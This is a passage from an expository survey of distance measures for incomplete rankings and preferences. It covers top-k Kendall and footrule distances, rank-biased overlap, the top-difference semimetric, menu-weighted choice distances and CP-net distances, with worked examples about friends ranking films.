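3. *Each film is on a different list.* Each person implicitly prefers their own, so the pair counts 1.
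4. *Both films are on one list, and neither is on the other.* The second person's order is unknown, and the pair counts p, the penalty parameter.

Hugo and Jon are now at distance 2. They disagree about a and b (case 1) and about c and d, of which Hugo listed only c and Jon only d (case 3). Iris and Jon, who seemed to agree perfectly, are at distance 4. Iris left out Jon's favourite, film b, and so implicitly ranks it below a, c and d, while Jon ranks it above all three. They also disagree about c and d. Hugo and Iris are at distance 2.

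The fourth case doesn't arise here, because each list contains only one film that the other lacks. When it does, p = 0 gives the smallest distance between completions of the two lists. Fagin and colleagues also proved that p = 1/2 gives both the average distance and the Hausdorff distance.

The average works as it does for ties, because when a list lacks both films, either order is equally likely. For the Hausdorff distance, suppose Hugo has to add the films that only the other person ranked, placing them below his own in the order that makes the distance largest. He adds them in the reverse of the other person's order, so every pair among them counts 1. The other person then adds the films that only Hugo ranked, in Hugo's order, so those pairs count 0. If the two lists are equally long, each has the same number of films that the other lacks, so exactly half of the case 4 pairs count 1.

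The result depends on both people ranking the same number of films. Dan ranked one film and Ana ranked five, so their K(1/2) is 3 but their Hausdorff distance is 6.

A simple method for the footrule is to put every missing film at one fixed place below the list, usually k + 1. Hugo, Iris and Jon each have one film missing, which goes in fourth place. The footrule distance is then 4 between Hugo and Iris, 6 between Iris and Jon, and 4 between Hugo and Jon.

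One can also fill places k + 1, k + 2 and so on with the films that are only on the other person's list, in any order. The order doesn't change the total displacement, because each of these films is higher on the other list and the places they fill always have the same sum. The smallest, average and Hausdorff footrule distances are therefore equal.

### Why the triangle inequality fails

Suppose three people name their two best films. The first lists films 1 and 2, the second 1 and 3, and the third 3 and 4.

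- The first two lists disagree only about films 2 and 3, so their distance is 1.
- The second and third disagree about 1 and 3 and about 1 and 4, so their distance is 2.
- The first and third have no film in common. Four pairs fall into case 3 and two into case 4, so their distance is 4 + 2p.

The route through the second list has length 3, which is less than 4 + 2p, so the four-case distance is not a metric for any penalty p from 0 to 1.

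This differs from the earlier result for ties, where p = 1/2 was enough. In that case everyone's preferences covered the same set of alternatives, but here the set changes with each comparison. The first step leaves out film 4, and the second leaves out film 2.

When every comparison includes all four films, each of the two steps becomes 2p longer, because pairs such as 2 and 4 now count as tied on one list and ordered on the other. The distances become 1 + 2p, 2 + 2p and 4 + 2p, and the triangle inequality holds when p is at least 1/2.

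| | 1 2 to 1 3 | 1 3 to 3 4 | Both steps | 1 2 to 3 4 directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K(1/2), films on either list | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| K(1/2), all four films | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Footrule, missing places filled in | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Footrule, missing films in third place | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

A fixed set isn't always available. Fagin and colleagues point out that someone comparing two search engines can't know which pages they index, or even how many. The footrule with a fixed place avoids the problem. A film on neither list has the same place on both, so it adds nothing to the distance. This footrule is therefore a metric even without a common set.

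The other distances are still *near metrics*, meaning that the direct distance is at most c times the total along any route, with the same constant c for lists of any length. Fagin and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to lying between some metric and c times that metric. Replacing each distance with the length of the shortest route through any number of other lists gives such a metric. The result obeys the triangle inequality by construction and is never larger than the original distance or smaller than 1/c of it.

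Fagin and colleagues prove bounds that give c = 4 for p = 0 and c = 6 for p = 1/2, though they say these aren't the best possible. In the example with four films, the direct distance is only 4/3 of the route for p = 0 and 5/3 for p = 1/2. A near metric still guarantees that two lists close to a third can't be arbitrarily far from each other. It also allows the footrule shortcut for finding a group's ranking, with a weaker guarantee.

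### Seven search engines

Fagin and colleagues tried their distance on seven search engines of the early 2000s. They took 750 queries that users had typed into an IBM metasearch engine, collected each engine's top 50 results, and averaged the distances, computed with p = 0 and expressed as a share of the maximum.

AOL Search and MSN Search were closest, at 0.28, followed by Lycos and AllTheWeb at 0.31. AltaVista and HotBot were farthest apart, at 0.94. AOL and MSN were competitors, but both got part of their data from a company called Inktomi. HotBot used Inktomi too, but its distance was 0.52 from AOL and 0.57 from MSN. Fagin and colleagues therefore suspected that HotBot ranked pages differently.

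Two lists of the same 50 pages can't be more than 0.49 apart, even if one reverses the other. The other 19 pairs of engines all exceeded that, so they must have returned different pages for many queries. But we can't tell from the distance whether an engine had never indexed a missing page or had ranked it below fiftieth place.

Missing items can account for most of such a distance. Suppose two top-ten lists have the same first five films in the same order and no others in common. With p = 0, their distance is 25 out of a possible 100, all of it from case 3. Reversing the five shared films on one list would add only 10. *An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) criticizes the distances of Fagin and colleagues for this and proposes counting the bits needed to describe the second list to someone who knows the first. The description covers which items the lists share, where those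 items stand, their order, and the remaining items. This puts all the differences on one scale, but the number of bits depends on the chosen code and on whether the full set of items is known.

Whether missing items should count so heavily depends on how far apart two lists with nothing in common should be. Fagin and colleagues suggest that reversing a list should put it about halfway between an identical list and one with no shared items. For long lists, the Kendall version with p = 0 and the footrule with missing items at k + 1 both do this. With p = 1/2, the reversed list is only a third of the way to a list with no shared items, so this penalty is less attractive here, although it works best for ties.

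### When a missing film was never considered

If Hugo has never seen film d, ranking it below c invents an opinion for him. Moreno-Centeno and Escobedo (2016), in *Axiomatic aggregation of incomplete rankings*, extended Kemeny and Snell's approach to judges who each rank only some of the candidates. They listed axioms for a distance between incomplete rankings and proved that exactly one distance satisfies them. As Escobedo, Moreno-Centeno and Yasmin (2022), in *An axiomatic distance methodology for aggregating multimodal evaluations*, explain, it compares only the shared alternatives and divides by the number of shared pairs:

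d = K(1/2) on the shared alternatives ÷ (m(m − 1)/2)

Here m is the number of shared alternatives, and d is 0 if m is less than 2. The distance runs from 0 for complete agreement on the shared alternatives to 1 for complete disagreement.

The division matters when combining rankings, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of films. Yoo, Escobedo and Skolfield (2018), in *A New Correlation Coefficient for Comparing and Aggregating Non-strict and Incomplete Rankings*, give an example with eleven judges. Ten of them compare only two films each:

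- Two prefer a to b.
- Two prefer b to c.
- Three prefer c to d.
- Two prefer d to e.
- One prefers b to e.

The eleventh judge ranks all five films e d c b a. The ranking a b c d e agrees with the first ten judges completely but contradicts the eleventh on all ten pairs, so its total is 10. Without the division, the best group rankings are e c d a b and c d e a b, each with a total of 7. The eleventh judge has outweighed most of the others by ranking more films. With the division, the eleventh judge can add at most 1 to a total. The best ranking is then a b c d e, with a total of 1, compared with 5.2 for e c d a b and 3.4 for c d e a b.

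Yoo and colleagues add that judges who know about the bias could gain influence by ranking as many items as possible. But giving each judge equal weight means that each comparison by the eleventh judge counts a tenth as much as anyone else's. That seems fair for a jury, but it is harder to justify if the aim is to find the best film and every comparison is equally reliable evidence.

The matching correlation coefficient is 1 − 2d. Unlike this coefficient, tau-x divides by all the pairs, including those that someone didn't rank. Two people who rank the same two of three films in opposite orders get −1/3 from tau-x and −1 from the matching correlation coefficient. Yoo and colleagues want to combine the preferences people stated, not to guess the rest. That is their reply to the objection that −1 is too extreme because the two people might agree about the third film.

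Their reply works better for groups than for pairs of people. A group ranking contains every film that each judge ranked, and a judge who ranked only one film has no effect on which group ranking is chosen. Between two people, a distance of zero based on a single shared film looks like agreement, and a single pair of films puts Hugo and Jon at the maximum distance. The triangle inequality still fails for Hugo, Iris and Jon. Yoo and colleagues require it only for the alternatives that all three people ranked, which here means only film a.

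Some distances count a missing comparison as a disagreement. Yoo and colleagues describe one that adds 5/3 when one person orders a pair and the other hasn't evaluated it, and 2 when they order it in opposite ways. If one person has ranked two films and the other hasn't seen one of them, that pair adds five sixths as much to the distance as it would if they had ranked the films in opposite orders.

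### Overlap from the top down

*Rank-biased overlap* (RBO) measures how many items two lists share near the top, without comparing pairs. Webber, Moffat and Zobel (2010) proposed it in *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* for lists that are incomplete or have only some items in common, such as search results. *Pattern-Based Graph Classification* (2025) uses it in place of Kendall's tau because tau needs the same objects in both rankings and gives every rank the same importance.

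At each depth d, the *agreement* A(d) is the number of items that are in the top d of both lists, divided by d. RBO is a weighted average of these agreements:

RBO = (1 − r) × (A(1) + r A(2) + r² A(3) + …)

The *persistence* r is between 0 and 1. Most papers call it p, but it is unrelated to the penalty parameter. It is the probability that an imagined reader going down both lists continues from one place to the next. With r = 0.9, this reader compares ten places on average. RBO is 1 for identical lists and 0 for lists with nothing in common.

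Hugo and Iris have the same favourite, share one of their top two films and share two of their top three, so their agreements are 1, 1/2 and 2/3. With r = 0.5, the first three places carry 87.5% of the weight. If the agreement stays at 2/3 further down the lists, RBO is 0.79. Depending on what the two would have listed next, it could be from 0.76 to 0.83. With r = 0.9, the first three places carry only 27% of the weight and the range is 0.37 to 0.93, so a high persistence makes little sense for short lists.

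Subtracting RBO from 1 gives a metric. At each depth, 1 − A(d) is proportional to the number of items that are in one top d but not the other. If an item is in Hugo's top d but not in Jon's, then Iris's top d must differ from one of theirs on that item. The triangle inequality therefore holds at every depth, and a weighted average preserves it. Fagin and colleagues used this argument for a similar measure that weights all depths up to k equally.

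Overlap measures something different from pair counting. Using all possible top-ten lists from 20 items, Fagin and colleagues calculated how much uncertainty about one measure remains when another is known, on a scale from 0 to 2 digits. Knowing K(1/2) left 0.49 digits of uncertainty about the Kendall version with p = 0, but 1.21 about their overlap measure. The choice between pairs and overlap can therefore matter more than the choice of p.

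Ties complicate RBO and are common in search results. Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *The Treatment of Ties in Rank-Biased Overlap*, found them in 72% of the rankings submitted to a web search evaluation between 2009 and 2014. Breaking ties by document number inflates the score, because tied documents then appear in the same order on both lists.

Corsi and Urbano compare three better treatments. Suppose Kit ties a and b for first place and ranks c below them. The agreement with Hugo at depth 1 depends on what the tie means:

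- If both films really are first, Kit's top place holds two films and Hugo's holds one. The one shared film counts twice and is divided by three, which gives 0.67.
- If the tie hides an unknown order and Hugo's list is the standard for judging Kit's, the agreement is the average over both orders, 0.5.
- If the order is unknown and neither list is the standard, a correction like the one in tau-b raises the agreement to 0.71.

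In a second paper, *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, Corsi and Urbano (2024) study the lowest and highest scores that ties allow. *A Flexible Resource for Top-Weighted Comparisons Between Sets and Rankings* (Moffat, Mackenzie and colleagues, 2025) provides software for RBO and three related measures.

RBO suits lists that people fill from the top. If Iris leaves film b off her list because she has never seen it, her overlap with Jon falls as much as if she had seen it and disliked it.

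### Inserting and deleting

The Ulam distance is half the number of deletions and insertions needed to turn one ranking into another. Counting these steps also works for lists of different items, because an inserted film need not have been on the list before. The *insertion–deletion distance* D is the smallest number of steps that turns one list into the other:

D = length of the first list + length of the second − 2 × length of their longest common subsequence

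Turning Hugo's a b c into Iris's a c d takes two steps, deleting b and inserting d. Iris and Jon are also at distance 2. Hugo and Jon rank no two films in the same order, so their distance is 3 + 3 − 2 = 4.

D is a metric on lists of any items and any length, for the same reasons that the Ulam distance is. Nobody has to specify a common set of films, because films on neither list don't affect D.

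D has the disadvantage of also measuring how much people have listed. If Hugo ranks ten films and a friend ranks three of them in the same order, their lists are at distance 7 even though they don't disagree about anything. Dividing D by the combined length of the lists reduces this effect but breaks the triangle inequality. For example, the lists "a" and "b" are then at distance 1, although each is only 1/3 from the list "a b". D also barely distinguishes opposite tastes from unrelated lists. Two top-ten lists in reverse order are at distance 18, and two with no film in common are at distance 20.

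### Who is closest depends on why films are missing

| | Treatment of a missing film | Hugo and Iris | Iris and Jon | Hugo and Jon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared films, normalized | no opinion | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Top-k Kendall distance | below every listed film | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Top-k footrule | in fourth place | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 1 − RBO, with r = 0.5 | not among the top films | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Insertion–deletion distance | one step to add or remove | 2 | 2 | 4 |

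Iris and Jon are the farthest apart by the three measures that treat a missing film as a worse one, because Iris left out Jon's favourite. Hugo and Jon are the farthest apart by the other two measures, because they order films a and b differently. The right answer depends on whether Iris has seen film b, so a formula alone can't determine it.

We can often ask each friend which films they have seen. We can then compare any two friends on the films both have seen, and put any that a friend didn't list at the bottom of that friend's ranking. Suppose Iris has seen b and Jon has never seen c. They have both seen a, b and d, which Iris ranks a d b and Jon ranks b a d, so they disagree about two of the three pairs. If Iris hasn't seen b, only a and d remain, and the two friends agree. This method doesn't treat unseen films as disliked, but it can still violate the triangle inequality because the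 films compared change from one pair of friends to the next.

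## What happens to a distance when constraints are added?

Hugo, Iris and Jon ranked different films because they had seen different ones. A film can also drop out for everyone at once. If the cinema withdraws film a, the other four films keep their order on each friend's list:

- Ana: b c d e
- Ben: b c d e
- Cleo: b d c e

Without film a, Ana and Ben agree completely, while Ana and Cleo still disagree about c and d. Ben is now closer to Ana than Cleo is by both the Kendall distance and the footrule, although Cleo was closer by both when all five films were included.

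These three friends, unlike Hugo, Iris and Jon, all have the same *menu*, or set of available alternatives, so the triangle inequality still holds for the shortened lists.

### Withdrawing an alternative

| Withdrawn film | Ana and Ben: K, F, U | Ana and Cleo: K, F, U |
|---|---|---|
| none | 4, 8, 1 | 2, 4, 2 |
| a | 0, 0, 0 | 1, 2, 1 |
| b, c or d | 3, 6, 1 | 1, 2, 1 |
| e | 3, 6, 1 | 2, 4, 2 |

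Removing a film can't increase the Kendall distance, because the order of every remaining pair stays the same. The distance falls by the number of discordant pairs that contain the film, which is at most n − 1. Removing film a lowers the distance between Ana and Ben by this maximum, since all four of their discordant pairs contain it.

The footrule is less simple because the films below the withdrawn one move up. In the rankings a b c and c b a, film b is second in both, but without a it is first in one list and second in the other. The total still can't rise. If the withdrawn film is at place i in one list and at a lower place j in the other, a remaining film's two places can move further apart only if that film is between places i and j in both lists. At most j − i − 1 films are, and each adds 1 to the total, while removing the withdrawn film subtracts j − i. The largest possible fall is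 2(n − 1), which film a also reaches.

When one film is withdrawn, the Ulam distance falls by 1 or stays the same, because the longest common subsequence loses at most one film. By definition, the distance is the smallest number of films that must be withdrawn for the two orders to agree.

A normalised distance can rise when a film is withdrawn, because the total number of pairs falls. Ana and Cleo both put film e last, so removing it leaves them with the same two discordant pairs, but out of six pairs instead of ten, and their share of discordant pairs rises from 0.2 to 0.33. Withdrawing one film can multiply this share by at most n/(n − 2), where n is the number of films before the withdrawal. This factor is 1.67 for five films but only 1.02 for 100.

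The share of discordant pairs, averaged over all n possible withdrawals, equals the share on the full menu, because every pair survives n − 2 of them. If each film is equally likely to drop out, the full-menu share is therefore a forecast that is correct on average, though it can be wrong for every individual withdrawal. Ana and Ben's share is 0.4 with all five films, 0 if a is withdrawn, and 0.5 if any other single film is withdrawn.

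### Adding a preference

A constraint can also apply to what we know about a person. Suppose Lena says only that she prefers a to b and d to e. Her partial order has 30 completions. She then adds that she prefers b to d. By transitivity she must also prefer a to d, b to e and a to e, so one statement settles four pairs. Only the position of film c is still unknown, with five places it can go.

| Lena compared with | Range of K before | Average before | K(1/2) before | Range of K after | Average after | K(1/2) after |
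|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (a b c d e) | 0 to 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 to 2 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Ben (b c d e a) | 4 to 9 | 6 | 5 | 4 to 6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| Ana's reverse (e d c b a) | 2 to 10 | 6 | 6 | 8 to 10 | 8.8 | 8 |

The range cannot widen, because a new statement only rules out completions. The average and the penalty-based distance K(1/2) can rise or fall. When a statement settles m pairs, each pair adds 0 or 1 instead of p, so K(p) falls by at most pm and rises by at most (1 − p)m. K(1/2) between Ben and Lena stays the same, because he agrees with two of her four new preferences and disagrees with the other two.

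The jump can be much larger in longer lists. Adding "x over y" puts x and everything above it over y and everything below it, which can settle up to n²/4 pairs among n items. Suppose someone has ranked five comedies and five thrillers separately. There are 252 ways to merge the two lists, but only one remains if the lowest-ranked comedy is preferred to the top-ranked thriller. That single preference settles 25 of the 45 pairs and can change K(1/2) by 12.5, more than a quarter of its maximum.

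How much a question settles depends on the answer. If Lena had preferred d to b, no other preference would have followed, and 25 of her 30 completions would have remained. Her actual answer, b over d, fits only the other five, so it was less expected and rules out more.

The two kinds of constraint can also interact. If film b drops out after Lena's three statements, deleting every statement that mentions b leaves only "d over e". This loses her preference for a over d, which we inferred through b but which doesn't depend on whether b is showing. It is safer to draw all the conclusions before removing the film.

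### Comparing choices from every menu

With film a gone, Ana, Ben and Cleo would all choose b. Cleo's disagreement with Ana about c and d matters for their choice only if b goes too. Nishimura and Ok argue that economists use preferences mainly to explain choices, and that a distance should therefore compare what people would choose. For every menu S of at least two alternatives, they compare the two people's best alternatives:

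D = Σ |M₁(S) △ M₂(S)|

M₁(S) contains the alternatives in S to which the first person prefers no other alternative in S, and M₂(S) is defined the same way for the second person. M₁(S) △ M₂(S) contains the alternatives that are in exactly one of these sets. Nishimura and Ok call D the *top-difference semimetric*. A semimetric can assign distance 0 to two different preferences.

If both people have full rankings, each has a single best film on every menu, so a menu adds 2 to their distance when their choices differ and 0 otherwise. Five films give 26 menus. Ana and Ben choose differently from the 15 menus that contain film a, so their distance D is 30 out of a possible 52. Ana and Cleo choose differently from ten menus, the eight that contain both a and b plus {c, d} and {c, d, e}, so their distance is 20. Ben and Cleo choose differently from nine, so their distance is 18, and Cleo is now closer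 to Ben than to Ana.

These three numbers are proportional to the distances in which each swap counted half as much as the one above it. Nishimura and Ok show that this always holds for full rankings. The weight halves at each place because every menu is given the same weight.

They use two examples to contrast D with the Kemeny–Snell–Bogart metric.

| Change to the original ranking | Kemeny–Snell–Bogart | Top-difference |
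|---|---|---|
| Five alternatives, top two swapped | 2 | 16 |
| Five alternatives, bottom two swapped | 2 | 2 |
| Four alternatives, second and last swapped | 6 | 8 |
| Four alternatives, total indecision | 6 | 17 |

Swapping the top two alternatives changes the choice from eight menus, while swapping the bottom two changes it only for the menu containing just those two. Nishimura and Ok illustrate this with the 2020 US presidential election. Two voters who disagree only about whether Trump or Biden comes first cast opposite votes, while two Trump supporters who disagree only about the order of the Green and Libertarian tickets vote the same way. The older metric assigns the same distance to both pairs of voters.

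The objection to counting a tie as half a disagreement is based on the case of four alternatives. Swapping the second and last alternatives changes the choice only from the four menus without the favourite. For someone who can't compare any of the four, every alternative on every menu counts as a best one. The six pairs add 1 each, the four menus of three add 2 each and the full menu adds 3, for a total of 17.

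The conclusion in that example seems right, but the size of the number is less convincing. With four alternatives, a complete reversal scores 22, more than total indecision. With six, a complete reversal scores 114 and total indecision scores 129. With ten, the scores are 2,026 and 4,097, so D would put someone with no preferences about twice as far from Ana as someone who disagrees with her about everything.

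This happens because D increases with every extra alternative an undecided person might accept. If that person picked at random from each menu, they would sometimes pick what Ana picks. With four alternatives, their choice would differ from hers on an average of 6.4 of the 11 menus, compared with four for the partly reversed ranking and 11 for the complete reversal. Counting differences in actual choices therefore supports Nishimura and Ok's ordering of their two cases, while still placing the undecided person closer to Ana than someone with the opposite ranking.

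### What the measure assumes

Nishimura and Ok derive D from four axioms. They apply to any preferences without cycles, even if some conclusions are missing.

1. *Additivity.* This is Kemeny's axiom, but with a stricter idea of "between".
2. *Unit.* Take someone who prefers everything else to a and b but hasn't compared those two. Adding "a over b" changes the distance by 1, whichever alternatives a and b are.
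3. *Counting menus.* Adding or deleting a single preference "a over b" changes the distance in proportion to the number of menus on which b stops or starts being a best alternative.
4. *Strict preferences only.* Two people with the same strict preferences are at distance 0.

Nishimura and Ok's additivity is weaker than Kemeny's because they use a stricter definition of "between". Suppose one person says only "a over b" and another says only "c over b". On the usual definition, someone with no preferences lies between them, since that person has every preference the two share and none that both lack. But when all three alternatives are available, the first two people rule out b and the person with no preferences doesn't, so Nishimura and Ok don't count that person as between them.

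Lena's last statement shows how the third axiom works. "b over d" rules out d on the eight menus that contain both films. Among the menus not already counted, "a over d" and "b over e" change four more each, and "a over e" changes two. The total is 18, so D between Lena and Ana falls from 33 to 15.

The order of these steps matters, and so does drawing the conclusions. Suppose film c is left out and Lena states a over b, b over d and d over e but doesn't notice what follows. Nishimura and Ok use this pattern as an example. The full ranking a b d e is at distance 5 from her statements, while the partial order that drops "b over d" is at distance 4. The nearest consistent preference can therefore omit one of her statements. Nishimura and Ok prove that the nearest one that keeps them all is always the *transitive closure*, which adds only the conclusions that follow.

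Without the second axiom, each alternative can have its own weight. For example, a political analyst might give the two main tickets more weight than the others. These weights change how much a difference in choice counts, but not how likely each menu is to occur.

### Counting without listing the menus

Twenty films give more than a million menus, and 30 give more than a billion. Fortunately, there is no need to go through them. Two people both choose film x from a menu exactly when x is on it and every other film on it is one that both rank below x. If B(x) is the number of such films, this happens on 2 to the power B(x) menus, counting the menu with only x on it. There are 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty menus in total, so for full rankings

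D = 2 × (2ⁿ − 1 − Σ 2^B(x))

For Ana and Cleo, B is 3 for a and b, 1 for c and d, and 0 for e. The sum is 8 + 8 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 21, and D = 2 × (31 − 21) = 20.

The same idea works for partial orders. For each film x, let f be the number of other films that the first person doesn't prefer to x, g the corresponding number for the second person, and h the number that neither person prefers to x. Then x is a best film for exactly one of them on 2^f + 2^g − 2 × 2^h menus, and D is the sum of these counts over all films. D can be computed in time polynomial in the number of films, which is an advantage over the distances based on completions, several of which are NP-hard to compute for partial orders.

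### Indifference and incomparability again

Because of the fourth axiom, D can assign distance 0 to two different preferences. If one person finds all five films equally good and another can't compare any of them, both have every film on every menu as a best film, so the distance between them is 0. D is a metric among partial orders, and also among complete preferences with ties, but not when the data contain both ties and incomparable pairs.

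This causes trouble for one of the uses that Nishimura and Ok propose, measuring how incomplete a preference is by its distance to the nearest complete one. Someone who can't compare any options is at distance 0 from someone who is indifferent between all of them, whose preference is complete, so the index would be 0 for the most indecisive person possible. Finn, who at least prefers a to b, would score 1, because no complete preference leads to exactly his choices. *Best Complete Approximations of Preference Relations* studies the search for the nearest complete preference, and anyone who uses that distance to score indecision has to deal with this case.

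### Making some menus likelier than others

Weighting all menus equally amounts to assuming that each film is available with probability one half, independently of the others. Real constraints rarely fit this assumption. A cinema usually shows most of the films on its programme, and a restaurant may be out of one dish but not half of its dishes.

One response is to weight each menu by its probability. Baldiga and Green (2010), in *Choice-based Measures of Conflict in Preferences*, define the distance between two rankings as the probability that the two people would choose differently from a randomly drawn menu. Any distribution over menus is allowed. If the menu is always a random pair, the distance is the share of discordant pairs. If every alternative is always available, the distance depends only on the two people's favourites. If the cinema is certain to withdraw film a, no possible menu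 contains a, so the distance between Ana and Ben is 0.

In *The Unavailable Candidate Model*, Lu and Boutilier (2010) study a simple case in which each alternative is unavailable with the same probability q, independently of the others. Their example is a hiring committee that ranks job candidates before it knows who will accept an offer. The committee goes down the list, so only the highest-ranked candidate who is still available matters.

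The probability that two people disagree is then

Σ (1 − q) × q^(r − 1) × (1 − q^s)

For each film, r is its place in the first person's list, and s is the number of films that only the second person ranks above it. The first person chooses the film if it is available and the r − 1 films above it aren't. The second person chooses a different film if at least one of the s films is available. For Ana and Ben, only film a contributes, and the probability is (1 − q)(1 − q⁴).

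The table leaves out menus with fewer than two films, from which nobody can choose differently.

| Availability | Ana and Ben | Ana and Cleo | Ben and Cleo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every film always available | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Each film missing 10% of the time | 90% | 82% | 10% |
| Each film missing 50% of the time | 58% | 38% | 35% |
| Each film missing 90% of the time | 42% | 22% | 40% |
| Exactly two films, picked at random | 40% | 20% | 40% |

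Cleo is closer to Ben when films are usually available, because they share a favourite, but closer to Ana when films are usually missing, because choices then depend on the whole list. The change comes at q of about 54%. Weights that shrink by a constant factor from place to place give the same threshold, because the two distances are proportional for full rankings. Weights that fall by 10% per place therefore correspond to films being missing nine times out of ten, so they are hard to justify if most films are showing.

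In *On the Weighted Top-Difference Distance*, Aveni, Crippa and Principi (2024) give each menu a weight that depends on its size, and each alternative a weight of its own. The Kendall distance, D, and Lu and Boutilier's model are all special cases, and each takes about n² steps to compute. Aveni and colleagues also prove that if no menu size has a negative weight, a swap near the top never counts less than one lower down. Weights based on menu size alone therefore can't produce a distance that gives the most weight to both ends of a list, such as the ten best and ten worst cities. That would require particular menus to be likely, such as a dinner menu with only pizza and steak left.

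### From two people to a group

Menu probabilities can also change a group's ranking. In an example from Baldiga and Green, 49 of 100 voters rank three candidates x y z, 48 rank them z y x, and 3 rank them y z x. Candidate y beats each of the others in a head-to-head vote, so the Kendall consensus puts y first, even though only 3 voters would choose y if all three candidates stood.

Gilbert, Portoleau and Spanjaard (2019), in *Beyond Pairwise Comparisons in Social Choice*, count every menu up to a chosen size once. With menus of two and three, the best group ranking is x y z, which disagrees with the voters' choices 201 times, compared with 243 for y z x, the Kendall consensus. If all pairs are equally likely, x y z beats the Kendall consensus once the probability that all three are on the menu exceeds about 3%.

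But a group ranking chosen this way can change when a candidate withdraws. Gilbert and colleagues point out that 51 of the 100 voters prefer y to x, so if z drops out, the group ranking becomes y x. If the group has already committed to x y z, it will pick x over y against the wishes of a narrow majority.

### Where the probabilities come from

The support for weighting menus is mostly mathematical. Baldiga and Green show that, for rankings without ties, their distance obeys the triangle inequality, and that it is a metric if every pair has some chance of being the whole menu. One could similarly weight the menus in Nishimura and Ok's sum for partial orders, and the triangle inequality would still hold because it holds on each menu separately. But Nishimura and Ok's axioms wouldn't justify the weighted sum, since the third requires every menu to count equally.

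To set the weights, Baldiga and Green (2013), in *Assent-maximizing social choice*, propose using data on how often each choice problem occurs. Lu and Boutilier suggest estimating availability from data or asking the voters, and they leave correlated availability for later work. Correlation is likely to matter in practice. If one distributor supplies both a and b, the two films will tend to become unavailable together, and a single value of q can't describe that.

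Menu probabilities don't help if the menu itself affects people's preferences. Baldiga and Green describe a choice pattern that psychologists use to illustrate the *compromise effect*. A person picks a over b, a over c and b over c when offered two at a time, but picks b when all three are available. No ranking fits all four choices, so there is no ranking to compare with Ana's. The top-difference idea still applies if we compare the choices directly. Christian Klamler proposed a distance that adds up the differences between two people's choices from every menu, without assuming that a preference lies behind them. Nishimura and Ok cite it as the counterpart of their own. Of the four menus, the person in the example differs from Ana only on the one with all three films.

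## How can conditional preferences over many features be compared?

A meal, a car or a flight combines several features. Someone with two options for each of m features faces 2ᵐ combinations, or *outcomes*. Li and Kazimipour, in *An Efficient Algorithm To Compute Distance Between Lexicographic Preference Trees*, give the example of five yes-or-no features, which produce 32 outcomes. Asking about every pair would take 496 questions. Twenty such features produce over a million outcomes and about 550 billion pairs.

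People are more likely to say things like "I prefer red wine with meat" than to rank so many outcomes one by one. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) shows how to derive an order of outcomes from such statements. A *conditional preference network*, or CP-net, consists of a diagram and a set of tables. The diagram has an arrow from the main course to the wine if the choice of main course affects which wine the person prefers. Each feature has a table of preferences, with one row for every combination of values of the features it depends on.

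Every row applies only when all else is equal. Boutilier and colleagues quote a philosopher who told his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant only a round table that was otherwise much like the square one in height, wood and price.

A CP-net stays small if each feature depends on few others. Twenty yes-or-no features that each depend on at most two others need no more than 80 rows.

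### Two people, four meals

Maya and Noah both prefer meat to fish. Maya prefers red wine with meat and white wine with fish, but Noah always prefers red wine.

Maya's preference for meat puts meat with white wine above fish with white wine. Her preferences about wine put meat with red above meat with white, and fish with white above fish with red. Together these statements give a full ranking:

meat and red > meat and white > fish and white > fish and red

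Noah's statements put meat with red wine at the top and fish with white wine at the bottom, but they don't determine whether he would rather have meat with white or fish with red. To answer that, he would have to say whether he cares more about the meat or the red wine, and he can't express such a trade-off in statements that hold all else equal.

Maya and Noah agree on four of the six pairs of meals. They rank fish with white and fish with red in opposite ways, and only Maya ranks meat with white against fish with red. The opposite ranking adds 1 to their distance, and the pair that only Maya ranks adds the penalty parameter p, so the distance is 1 + p. At p = 1/2, the distance is 1.5, or 0.25 after dividing by the six pairs.

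*On the Distance Between CP-nets* (Loreggia, Mattei and colleagues, 2018) defines the distance between two CP-nets by comparing the partial orders that follow from them, with p at least 1/2 and below 1. The result is divided by the number of pairs that at least one person orders.

### What makes the exact distance hard to compute?

A CP-net ranks one outcome above another if the first can be turned into the second by changing one feature at a time, each time for the worse. Deciding whether such a sequence of changes exists is NP-hard in general, and computing the exact distance between two CP-nets requires deciding this for every pair of outcomes. In experiments by Loreggia and colleagues, computing one distance between nets with nine features took about 33 seconds.

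Checking whether the distance is zero is easy for the nets Loreggia and colleagues study, which have complete tables and no circular dependencies, although they state that no fast method can do it unless P = NP. They argue that the distance is zero exactly when two nets lead to the same order, and that checking this is a known hard problem. But a net of this kind directly orders every pair of outcomes that differ in one feature, and all its other comparisons follow from those. Two nets therefore lead to the same order exactly when their tables agree, once each table has a row for every feature that matters to either person. The difficulty is in computing nonzero distances, which they only conjecture to be hard.

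### Shortcuts through the tables

They propose two approximations that work from the tables alone. *O-CPD* puts the features in a fixed order and sorts the outcomes by the first feature, then by the second, and so on, as a dictionary sorts words. This turns each net into a full ranking, and O-CPD is the share of discordant pairs between the two rankings. No feature may depend on a later one in either person's net.

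With the main course first, Noah's ranking becomes meat and red, meat and white, fish and red, fish and white. It differs from Maya's on one of the six pairs, so O-CPD is 1/6, or about 0.17.

*I-CPD* doesn't need a shared order of features, so it still works if one person picks the wine to suit the food and the other picks the food to suit the wine. It first gives both people's tables the same rows, which splits Noah's preference for red wine into one row for meat and one for fish. It then adds up the rows on which the tables differ. A row's weight is the number of one-feature comparisons it settles, doubled for every other feature that depends directly on this one. Dividing by the largest possible total gives 1/6 again for Maya and Noah. (The published formula counts only one row per feature in that total, which would allow distances above 1. The figures here count every row.)

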